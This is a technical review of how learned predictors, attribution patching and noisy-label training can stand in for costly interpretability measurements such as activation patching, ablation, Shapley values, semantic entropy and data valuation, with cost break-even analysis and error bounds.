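# Replacing Expensive Interpretability Measurements with Learned Predictors

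## What is measured, why it is expensive and what a predictor replaces

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on the network. A researcher changes one thing, such as a word of the input or the output of an internal component, then runs the network again and records how its final output changes. One such run, called a forward pass, takes little compute, but a full measurement may require thousands or even billions of them, and the next input requires as many again.

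One way to reduce the computation is to run the procedure on a limited number of cases and train a second model to predict its result on the rest. The *target model* is the network under study, and the *reference measurement* is the quantity the procedure yields. The second model, called a *learned predictor*, is trained on *labels*, which are reference measurements or noisy estimates of them, and then predicts the quantity for new cases. *Amortization* means training the predictor once so that each later prediction takes little computation.

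### Five costly measurements

*Activation patching* locates the components of a network that carry a given piece of information. An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs during a run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the technique with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs a language model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the output. The experimenter then repeats the Colosseum run, but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for producing the answer. The paper measures the effect as the gap between the model's scores for "Paris" and "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means the patch changed nothing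 and 1 means it fully restored the original behaviour.

*Ablation* is a blunter method that removes or masks part of the network or its input and measures the effect. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. They repeatedly delete a random selection of sentences and compute the probability the model then assigns to its original answer. Two sentences account for most of that probability.

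Removing parts one at a time misleads when the parts work together. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as positive with probability 0.7 when it reads "not bad", 0.1 when it reads only "bad", 0.4 when it reads only "not", and 0.5 when both words are hidden. Deleting "not" costs 0.6 and deleting "bad" costs 0.3, which makes 0.9 in all, although the two words together raised the probability by only 0.2. *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit so that the shares add up. With *d* features, and with *f(S)* for the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are present, the share of feature *i* in the form given by Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, is

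$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

A feature's value is the average change in the output when the feature is added to every possible set of the others, with equal weight for each size of set. "Not" changes the output by −0.1 when added alone and by +0.6 when added to "bad", so its value is 0.25. "Bad" changes it by −0.4 when added alone and by +0.3 when added to "not", so its value is −0.05. The two values sum to 0.2, which is the total change from adding both words.

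Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output on every subset of the input features, and 20 features have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, subsets. Images and pages of text have too many features for this, so the usual substitute is KernelSHAP, which evaluates a random sample of subsets and estimates the values by regression. Even that is slow. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 forward passes and 23.37 seconds for each question about an image.

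*Semantic entropy* measures how far a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues proposed it as a way to detect fabricated answers, and Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, set out the steps. Sample several answers, typically ten. Group those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall together; a second language model decides this by checking whether each answer implies the other. Then take the share *p<sub>k</sub>* of answers in each group and compute

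$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

If all ten answers name Paris, the entropy is 0. If seven name Paris, two name Lyon and one names Marseille, it is 0.80 (with natural logarithms), and if they name ten different cities, it is 2.30. This procedure takes five to ten times as much compute as answering the question once, which is small compared with the other measurements but a lot for a service that answers millions of questions.

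The fifth measurement is *data valuation*, the worth of a single training example. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, imagine training a classifier for heart disease on the records of a thousand patients, and ask how much each record contributed to its accuracy. Their method, Data Shapley, uses the formula above with patients in place of features. Here *f(S)* is the accuracy of a classifier trained from scratch on only the patients in *S*, so every evaluation requires a training run. They estimate the values by adding patients one by one in a random order, retraining after each addition, and repeating the process with new orders. A single order can take a thousand training runs, though Ghorbani and Zou stop adding patients once the accuracy levels off.

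### How the cost grows

In a language model, activation patching takes one forward pass for each component at each token (a word or fragment of a word that the model handles as a unit), so the number of passes is the number of components times the number of tokens. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP\** that a prompt of 1,024 tokens contains 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand forward passes a second, testing them all would take a month for one pair of prompts. Researchers usually want an average over many pairs, and a hundred pairs would take more than eight years at the same speed. A longer prompt increases the time because it both adds positions to test and makes each pass slower. Testing whole layers instead of neurons takes fewer passes but gives a coarser answer.

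The number of measurements over subsets grows faster still, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Sampling avoids measuring every subset, but it must be repeated for every input. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of faster methods, puts the time for one explanation with SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP, at about 27 seconds for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The images come from CIFAR-10, and explaining its 50,000 training images one after another would take about sixteen days.

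### Three things called surrogates

Papers in this area use the word "surrogate" for three devices that have little in common beyond being cheaper than the full measurement.

One is a simple model fitted separately to each example. LIME, a widely used explanation method, perturbs a single input many times, records the output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The model's coefficients are the explanation. ContextCite works the same way. For the Antarctic text, it used 32 random deletions and fitted a linear model that pushes most coefficients to zero, which is why 32 runs could be enough for 98 sentences. Each coefficient applies to one sentence of that text and has no meaning for any other text, so the next answer needs another 32 runs.

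Another kind of predictor is a formula that requires no fitting or training. The gradient of the output with respect to an internal part of the network gives the rate at which the output would respond to a very small change in that part, and one backward pass computes it for all parts. Attribution patching uses these gradients to estimate the results of activation patching.

A learned predictor trains on measurements from many examples and then predicts the results for examples that nobody has measured. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces one, AT2, for the same problem as ContextCite. AT2 uses the target model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and AT2 learns one coefficient per head. It scores a sentence by multiplying each weight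 the sentence receives by the coefficient of its head and adding the results. Learning the coefficients took 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single pass, while the per-example fit needs at least 32 passes for similar quality.

A method is a learned predictor if it can handle a new case. Its mathematical form does not decide this, since ContextCite and AT2 are both linear. Covert and colleagues apply this test to datamodels, a technique that fits a linear regression to find which training examples influenced a given prediction. They conclude that it is not amortization, because the regression cannot produce scores for new data points.

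Learned predictors of this sort, which are the subject here, exist for all five measurements:

- **Activation patching.** *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a language model to state whether a patch would change the target model's output, and to what.
- **Input ablation.** AT2 predicts the effect of removing parts of the text.
- **Shapley values.** Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a predictor that needs 0.13 seconds where their KernelSHAP reference needs 23.37.
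- **Semantic entropy.** Kossen and colleagues trained a linear classifier that reads the target model's internal state during one answer and predicts whether the entropy over ten answers would be high or low.
- **Data valuation.** As early as 2019, Ghorbani and Zou fitted a random forest, a standard statistical model built from decision trees, to the values of patients in their training set, and used it to choose among 2,000 new patients without any further retraining.

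### What can go wrong with a stand-in

When a prediction replaces a measurement, one question is how much accuracy is lost. A pharmacist who estimates the number of tablets in a heap by weighing them can learn how often the estimate is wrong, and by how many tablets, by also counting the tablets in enough heaps and comparing the results.

The other question is which patterns in the predictions come from the predictor. A weather service might have thermometers in a few dozen towns and make a temperature map by interpolating between them. The map may be right to within a degree almost everywhere, but it will show temperature changing smoothly across the hills whether or not it does, because interpolation produces smooth changes. The map is accurate enough for choosing a coat, but someone who uses it to study whether cold air collects in the valleys will conclude that it doesn't, based on a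 smoothness that the interpolation created.

High accuracy does not rule out patterns in a predictor's output that the original measurement would not have produced. The Shapley predictor of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues correlates at about 0.99 with KernelSHAP on two test sets of 64 and 84 samples, but the comparison uses only one summary score per sample. It does not test whether the scores of individual words and image regions contain regularities that KernelSHAP would not have found. Chuang and colleagues point out that a shared explainer learns the overall distribution of explanations instead of focusing on each case, which may reduce their quality. Its explanations would probably make unusual cases look more typical than they are.

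### The reference measurement depends on its definition

The reference measurement, which we have treated as the truth so far, is true only relative to a procedure, and that procedure involves choices.

The most consequential choice is what to put in place of a removed part. Researchers can replace an internal activation with zero (zero ablation), its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or its value on some other input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared such options on the components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model must work out who received an object. As a yardstick, they replaced each activation with its value on the same sentence with different names. The ranking of components under mean ablation correlated with that yardstick at 0.825, and the ranking under zero ablation at 0.590. They also searched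 for the constant that does the least damage, which for the median component was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation. They attribute the rest of the damage from zero ablation to the zero itself, which gives later parts of the network misleading information, rather than to the loss of what the component had computed.

The choice of how to remove a token can even reverse a conclusion. The summary score of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measures how far an answer follows the wording of the question instead of the image, and a positive score means a pull toward the answer that the text alone would produce. They computed it on 100 questions, using several ways of removing a token. Wrong answers had a mean score of +0.181 when the removed tokens were masked so that the model could not attend to them, but −0.154 when an average token was substituted. The two versions still ranked the questions almost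 identically, with a correlation of 0.947, so two sets of scores can correlate highly and still disagree about whether the effect is positive or negative.

The result of activation patching also depends on the direction of patching, the choice of second prompt and the method of corruption. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a circuit in which a component C works only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone in a run on the altered prompt has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a run on the original prompt breaks the behaviour. The first test by itself would therefore make A look irrelevant, although the behaviour depends on it. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that register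 the language. Zhang and Nanda reran a well-known experiment that had located factual recall in the early-middle layers of a language model by adding random noise to the subject of the sentence. When they swapped in another subject instead, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared.

Even with every choice fixed, the number may not measure what its name suggests. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the patching effect of a component also includes interactions, meaning how much its influence depends on the state of other components. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) tests whether ablation damage reflects what a block of an image classifier had computed. It compares ordinary mean ablation with a disturbance of exactly the same size at the same place, but with scrambled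 content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the two reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, with an average difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. This is partly because removing a single block of this model does little harm anyway. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, mean ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled disturbance, so the test can detect content where it matters.

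The other measurements also depend on how they are made. Semantic entropy varies with the sampling settings and with the model that judges whether two answers agree. Ghorbani and Zou stress that the value of a patient's record depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other patients in the dataset. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) adds that the values are highly unstable when training involves chance.

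A learned predictor inherits all of this from its labels. If trained on mean-ablation results from MambaVision, it would mostly learn which positions in the network are fragile, and its predictions could still be very accurate. Users also can't switch to a different definition after training. ContextCite deletes a sentence from the text, while AT2 learned from ablations that leave the text in place and mask the tokens. Scores trained on one of these measurements are evidence about the other only to the extent that someone has checked that the two agree.

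## Choosing between exact measurement, a formula and a learned predictor

A learned predictor takes little compute to run, but its training labels come from the same compute-intensive procedure it replaces. Whether training is worthwhile depends on how many new cases someone wants to measure and whether a method that needs no training would work well enough. Such a method exists for activation patching, so a predictor is worth training there only if it outperforms that method.

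### When training pays for itself

Suppose a researcher labels *N* training cases at a cost of *c*<sub>label</sub> each, spends *C*<sub>fit</sub> on fitting the predictor, and then applies it to new cases at *c*<sub>pred</sub> each. Measuring those cases directly would cost *c*<sub>exact</sub> each. The predictor becomes the cheaper option once the number of new cases exceeds

$$n^*=\frac{N\,c_{\text{label}}+C_{\text{fit}}}{c_{\text{exact}}-c_{\text{pred}}},$$

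which is the cost of training divided by the saving per case.

For AT2, the attention-based predictor of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, labeling 2,000 training examples takes 64,000 forward passes, and fitting adds little computation. Each new example then takes under half a pass, compared with 32 for ablation, so AT2 saves computation after about 2,032 examples (64,000 divided by 31.5). For 500 texts, training and using AT2 would take about four times as many passes as running the ablations. For 100,000 texts, the ablations would take about 28 times as many passes as AT2.

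The break-even point is close to the size of the training set when a label takes as much compute as a measurement, because the numerator is then at least *N* times *c*<sub>exact</sub> and the denominator is slightly less than *c*<sub>exact</sub>. The predictor must therefore handle more cases than it was trained on before it saves compute. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks that replace physical simulations. A predictor can break even sooner if its labels take less compute than the measurement it replaces. For example, if AT2's scores are good enough for a user who would otherwise run 256 ablations per text, that user breaks even after about 250 texts.

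Making the predictor faster hardly helps. If AT2 took no time, the break-even point would fall only from 2,032 examples to 2,000. For the same reason, the speed-up per example is a poor guide to the total saving. AT2 is at least 64 times faster per example than 32 ablations, but over 3,000 examples it reduces the total time by a factor of only 1.5. Huang and colleagues found the same in the showcase application of the Fourier neural operator, a well-known network for physical equations. Its speed-up of 440 times per query shrank to about 1.5 after they counted the training data and the training.

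The numerator should also include the compute used for testing the predictor and for failed training attempts. Testing on 400 further examples with 32 ablations each would add 12,800 passes and move AT2's break-even point to about 2,440. If the target model or the reference measurement changes, this compute has to be spent again. Whether a predictor saves compute overall also depends on what counts as a case. A study of a hundred prompts is far too small for a predictor that needs 2,000 prompts to break even, but a single long prompt contains billions of combinations of neuron and position, and a predictor that works on those could break even within one prompt.

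### Attribution patching as a Taylor expansion

Attribution patching has no training cost to recover. Let *M(a)* be the score that the researcher reads from the network's output, such as the gap between two candidate answers, written as a function of one component's activation *a*. On the second prompt this activation is *a* + *δ*, and the result of activation patching is

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a).$$

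If *M* is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives the same change as a sum of terms:

$$\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta).$$

The gradient ∇*M(a)* is the slope of the score at the starting point. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes, and *Φ* collects everything of higher order. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

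$$\hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

If a neuron's activation would rise from 2 to 5, the change *δ* is 3, and with a gradient of 0.1 the estimated effect is 0.3. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives *δ* for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. For the Chinchilla prompt, which has 2.7 billion neuron positions, these three passes replace the 2.7 billion needed for exact measurement.

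The estimate is exact when the score responds linearly, but useless when the gradient at the starting point is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that KL divergence, a popular metric, always has this problem. It measures how far the patched network's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum. The gradient there is therefore zero, and so is every component's estimated effect.

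Syed and colleagues also made an early check of the formula's accuracy with a better-behaved metric. They used a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and scored the connections between components rather than the components. The formula accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact results from activation patching (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look twice as large as they are. That reading is doubtful because scatter alone could produce such a slope. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and an ordinary least-squares line through two equally spread sets of scores has a slope equal to their correlation. The worst outliers provide more direct evidence of overstatement. As Syed and colleagues moved an activation gradually from one value to the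 other, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change overstated the total change.

The scores were still useful despite the weak agreement. Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections and compared them with circuits (the parts of a network responsible for one task) that researchers had worked out by hand. Averaged over three tasks, the formula recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an automated method built on activation patching. The formula may therefore measure each effect poorly but still be a decent guide to which connections matter. Syed and colleagues acknowledge, however, that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard.

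### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, which are components with a large effect and a small attribution score. They found two common causes.

One is saturated attention. A model scores how well the current token's query matches each earlier token's key, and a softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. As one key's score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the patch lowers a key's score, relative to the other tokens, from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the formula predicts a fall of 0.020, less than a fortieth of the true change. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the linear estimate only for the layers after it. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute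 than two forward passes, and it removed many of the false negatives on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect can change it to −0.99, which reduces the estimated total to 0.01. The worst false negatives on Pythia-12B included components whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, so a cancellation that depends on one layer no longer brings the component's estimate close to zero.

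Researchers usually rank all components with the formula and then measure only the top of the list exactly. This catches overestimates but misses false negatives, which are important components that the formula ranks near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching random groups of the remaining components. If no group has much effect, researchers can put a statistical bound on the effect of any component they missed.

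### Curvature in the later network

These remedies deal with particular places where the straight line fails. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat the error as a whole. Subtracting the estimate from the Taylor expansion leaves

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta).$$

The error is a quadratic term plus a remainder, which is at most *L*‖*δ*‖³/6 if *L* bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path. The quadratic term dominates for small patches, because doubling the patch size multiplies that term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight.

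Researchers can compute the quadratic term without ever writing out *H*. They take the gradient, multiply it by *δ*, and differentiate the result again. This gives the Hessian-vector product *Hδ*, and a dot product with *δ* completes the term. Adding half of it to the attribution score gives the corrected estimate. Dividing the correction by the original estimate gives a reliability score,

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

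A value near 0 means that curvature hardly matters, while a value of 1 means that it could cancel the estimate or double it.

In GPT-2-small, one attention head in the fifth layer detects repeated names, which helps the model work out who received an object. Activation patching gives this head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, while attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The reliability score of 1.32 is a clear warning that the attribution patching estimate may be inaccurate. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, but this recovers only about 39% of the difference between the two measurements.

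Zhang and Wang show that the formula can't be corrected accurately using only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, although this would avoid a second backward pass. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Local curvature predicts almost nothing about the formula's error because most of the network's curvature comes from the later layers that the change passes through.

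With the network's full curvature, the correction reduces the error for a typical attention head by 72% in Pythia-410M, 75% in GPT-2-small and 90% in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Results are mixed for the components with the largest effects, which matter most to a researcher. The table gives the average error on the top five as a percentage of the range of true effects. The recipient task uses the sentences about who received an object, with a name swapped. In the factual task, the model completes a fact after a random token has replaced one of the words.

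| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small, recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recipient | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
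| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On the recipient task in Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error because the patch was so large that the quadratic term overshot. The five-step version divides the patch into five equal parts and recomputes the slope and curvature at the start of each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of 25.

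On the factual task, errors are still 32% to 64% with five steps. Zhang and Wang also tried Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the whole path and would give the exact effect with enough steps. With ten steps, its errors were nearly the same, at 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B and 63.9% for Pythia-410M, so the large errors are not specific to the second-order formula.

The reliability score catches most bad estimates but also flags many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two thirds of the flags were false. The score also saves less computation than it seems to, because it contains the same quadratic term as the one-step correction. Anyone who has computed the score already has that correction, so the score is mainly useful for deciding which components deserve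 several steps or an exact measurement.

### Comparing methods at equal accuracy or equal compute

A correction or predictor can reduce error and still not be worth the computation it requires. Computational physicists have a long record of mistakes in weighing accuracy against computing time. They use partial differential equations to describe how quantities such as the velocity of a fluid change in space and time, and standard solvers approximate the solution on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate solution but takes longer to compute. Many research groups have trained neural networks on the output of these solvers to replace them. Like learned predictors in interpretability, these networks trade some accuracy for speed.

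McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed this work for equations related to fluids. They judged that 60 of the 76 articles claiming to beat a standard solver (79%) had compared against a weak baseline. Some researchers timed the network against the highly accurate solver that had produced its training data, although the same solver on a coarser grid would have been much faster and as accurate as the network. Others chose a solver that was slow for the problem. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. One reported speed-up fell from a thousand times to seven, and a network reported as 24 times faster was ten times slower.

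Selective reporting adds to the problem. Of the articles that claimed an advantage, 80% mentioned speed or computing requirements in the abstract. For comparison, McGreivy and Hakim sampled articles on physics-informed neural networks, which experts know to be slower than standard solvers for such problems, and only 8% of those abstracts mentioned either.

They conclude that a fair comparison must hold either accuracy or running time equal, and must use an efficient standard method. The first requirement follows from the fact that almost every method can trade accuracy for speed. A solver on a coarse grid is orders of magnitude faster than itself on a fine one, and nobody would call that progress. The break-even rule therefore needs an error tolerance *ε*:

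$$n^*(\varepsilon)=\frac{C_{\text{label}}(\varepsilon)+C_{\text{fit}}(\varepsilon)}{c_{\text{exact}}(\varepsilon)-c_{\text{pred}}(\varepsilon)},$$

where *C*<sub>label</sub> is now the cost of all the labels, and each cost belongs to the cheapest version of the method that keeps the error below *ε*. If the predictor cannot reach *ε*, or costs as much per case as the alternative, there is no break-even point at all.

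The Shapley predictor of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues is about 180 times faster than KernelSHAP with 1,500 forward passes, but a user who can accept the predictor's errors could also accept a rougher run of KernelSHAP. Sampling error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. If the predictor's error were four times that of the 1,500-pass estimate, KernelSHAP would need only about 94 passes to match it, and the predictor's speed-up would be about 11. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this kind of comparison possible for AT2 by reporting results for the per-example method at 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations.

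Whether a network or a solver is faster can also depend on the error tolerance. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared neural networks with standard solvers on flow through porous ground, a two-dimensional fluid and the air pressure on vehicles, leaving out the computation needed to generate data and train the networks. In all three problems, the networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy and the solvers were better at high accuracy. More training data and larger networks brought diminishing gains. When Huang and colleagues included data and training for flow through porous ground, the network needed more than 30,000 queries to break even at errors below 1%. With a thousand training solutions, refining the output grid from 64 by 64 to 512 by 512 raised the break-even point from about 30,000 queries to 900,000. The finer grid slowed the network without making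 it more accurate, because its accuracy depended on its training data, while a solver could match that accuracy on a coarse grid.

The Hessian correction looks like a much weaker choice under the same rule. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per attention head for one step and ten for five steps. One forward pass gives the exact effect of patching that head, so a correction computed head by head takes more compute than the measurement it approximates. It can save compute only if one calculation serves many components. Zhang and Wang describe such a version for large models, with two backward passes per prompt. But this version moves all components together, which adds their interactions to each one's quadratic term, whereas activation patching moves one component at a time.

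In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the interaction terms in Qwen3-8B, combined as the root of their summed squares, were typically 77 times as large as a head's own curvature when all 1,152 attention heads were included. They also found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact checks on this model, partly because the checks ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

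They also compared the methods on the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with error measured as a share of the total effect. On the recipient task, attribution patching alone took 0.3 seconds per layer and left an error of 1.47%. Correcting the 256 neurons with the largest estimates took 18.7 seconds and left an error of 1.32%, while exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates took 2.6 seconds and left 1.29%. Exact measurement was also faster and more accurate than correction on the other two tasks. Measuring all 14,336 neurons in a layer took 125 seconds and left no approximation error.

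So the baseline for a learned predictor of patching effects is attribution patching followed by as many exact checks as fit in the predictor's budget. Some learned methods beat this baseline over a long enough analysis. GUIDED-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in the same paper, learns corrections to average effects. Where these corrections help, they are projected to save as much computation as it took to learn them after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For semantic entropy, no gradient passes through the sampling and grouping of answers, so the baseline is the same procedure with fewer samples.

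| Situation | Reasonable choice | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer new cases than the break-even number | Exact measurement, on a random sample if there are still too many cases | Whether the sum includes labels, fitting and testing |
| A few hundred components per prompt, such as attention heads | Activation patching of every component | The number of prompts, since each one repeats the cost |
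| Millions of components, of which only the largest effects matter | Attribution patching, then exact checks from the top of the list | Saturated queries and keys, and random groups of the components left unchecked |
| Far more cases than the break-even number, with a fixed target model and a moderate tolerance | A learned predictor | Its error against cheaper versions of the exact procedure at equal compute |
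| A tolerance stricter than the predictor's error on exactly measured cases | Exact measurement, with more samples if the procedure is noisy | Whether the conclusion really depends on that much accuracy |

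## Making the training labels: noise is tolerable, bias is not

Making labels takes most of the compute for a learned predictor, so the break-even point depends on how accurate each label has to be. A near-exact set of Shapley values for one photograph takes about a million forward passes. With five million passes, a researcher could label five photographs that accurately, or nearly 10,000 photographs with 512 passes each. Five examples are too few to train on, but the 512-pass labels would each contain a lot of random error.

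Covert and colleagues show that a predictor trained on labels this noisy can be far more accurate than the labels themselves, provided that the labels are right on average. They call this *stochastic amortization*. Adding more labels does not correct a bias in them.

### Why noise averages out and bias stays

Take one case with the reference value *a*. A labelling procedure returns a random value *ã*, whose average over many runs is *m*. The difference between *m* and *a* is the procedure's *bias*, and the variance of *ã* around *m*, written *V*, is its *noise*. Training with squared error penalises a prediction *g* by (*g* − *ã*)². Averaged over runs, the penalty is

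$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g-\tilde a)^2\bigr]=(g-m)^2+2(g-m)\,\mathbb{E}[m-\tilde a]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(m-\tilde a)^2\bigr]=(g-m)^2+V.$$

The middle term is zero because the labels average *m*. The noise *V* does not depend on *g*, so the penalty is smallest when *g* equals *m*. If the procedure is unbiased, *m* is the reference value, and training has the same optimum as it would with exact labels. If *m* is too high by 1, the optimal prediction is also too high by 1, and more labels only bring the trained prediction closer to that wrong value.

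One noisy label per case is enough, because a predictor uses the same parameters for every case and so averages the noise over similar ones. A predictor flexible enough to memorise each label would reproduce the noise, so training has to stop before that happens. The predictor's inputs must also determine the answer; otherwise it learns an average over all cases that share the same inputs.

Covert and colleagues extend this to a whole set of cases. Let *L* be the predictor's mean squared error against the reference values and *L̃* its mean squared error against the labels. With *V* now the average noise and *B* the average squared bias,

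$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde L-V}-\sqrt{B}\right)^2\;\le\;L\;\le\;\left(\sqrt{\tilde L-V}+\sqrt{B}\right)^2.$$

A researcher can observe the loss *L̃* but wants to know the true error *L*. The difference *L̃* − *V* is the part of the loss that better training could still remove, and its square root is the typical distance from the prediction to the average label. The square root of *B* is the typical distance from the average label to the reference value. These two distances can add up or partly cancel, which gives the upper and lower limits on *L*. Without bias, both limits equal *L̃* − *V*, so any reduction in *L̃* reduces *L* by the same amount. With perfect training, *L̃* falls to *V* and *L* equals *B*, however many labels there are.

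Suppose the reference value is 4. Source A returns 0 or 8 with equal probability, and source B returns 4.5 or 5.5.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | 4 | 5 |
| Noise *V* | 16 | 0.25 |
| Squared bias *B* | 0 | 1 |
| Expected squared error of one label | 16 | 1.25 |
| Expected squared error after averaging 1,600 labels | 0.01 | 1.0002 |

A single label from B is about 13 times as accurate as one from A, but after averaging 1,600 labels, A is about 100 times as accurate as B. B is better only when there are fewer than 16 labels to average. A small bias therefore does little harm while noise dominates, but it limits accuracy as labels accumulate.

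The bias does not show up in the training loss. With source B, predictions of 4.9 and 5.1 have the same expected loss of 0.26, but one has a true squared error of 0.81 and the other 1.21. These are exactly the lower and upper limits given by the bound.

Noise does slow training. For a linear predictor trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining error that grows with the noise and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps. When noise dominates, ten times as much noise can require about ten times as many steps to reach the same error. They expect neural networks to behave similarly, although the proof does not cover them.

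### Tests on photographs and training data

Covert and colleagues first tested the idea on an image classifier that divides each photograph into 196 patches. They labelled 9,469 photographs using KernelSHAP with 512 random subsets of patches for each. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by weighted least-squares regression, which would give the exact values if it used every subset. Using only a sample introduces some bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. The predictor was a copy of the classifier with a few new layers. To get reference values, they ran KernelSHAP with a million subsets on 100 photographs.

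The predictor's squared error was similar to that of KernelSHAP with about 20,000 subsets, 40 times as many as each label used. Across several label qualities and accuracy measures, the predictors were about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets.

Labelling the 9,469 photographs took about 4.8 million forward passes, and 50 rounds of training would add the equivalent of 1.7 million. For a researcher who would otherwise use 20,000 subsets per photograph, the predictor starts to save compute after about 330 photographs. Covert and colleagues also compared the methods at equal compute. KernelSHAP used 2,440 subsets per photograph, while the labels used 2,257 and the remaining compute went to training the predictor. The predictor was more accurate than KernelSHAP at every dataset size from 250 photographs to about 10,000.

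SGD-Shapley, which has a known bias, did not work as a source of training labels. It approaches the solution of the same least-squares problem in many small steps, each using a few subsets. Its labels often had a lower squared error than those from KernelSHAP or permutation sampling, an unbiased method that adds the patches in random orders and averages each patch's effect. But the predictor trained on SGD-Shapley labels was less accurate than those labels on all four measures.

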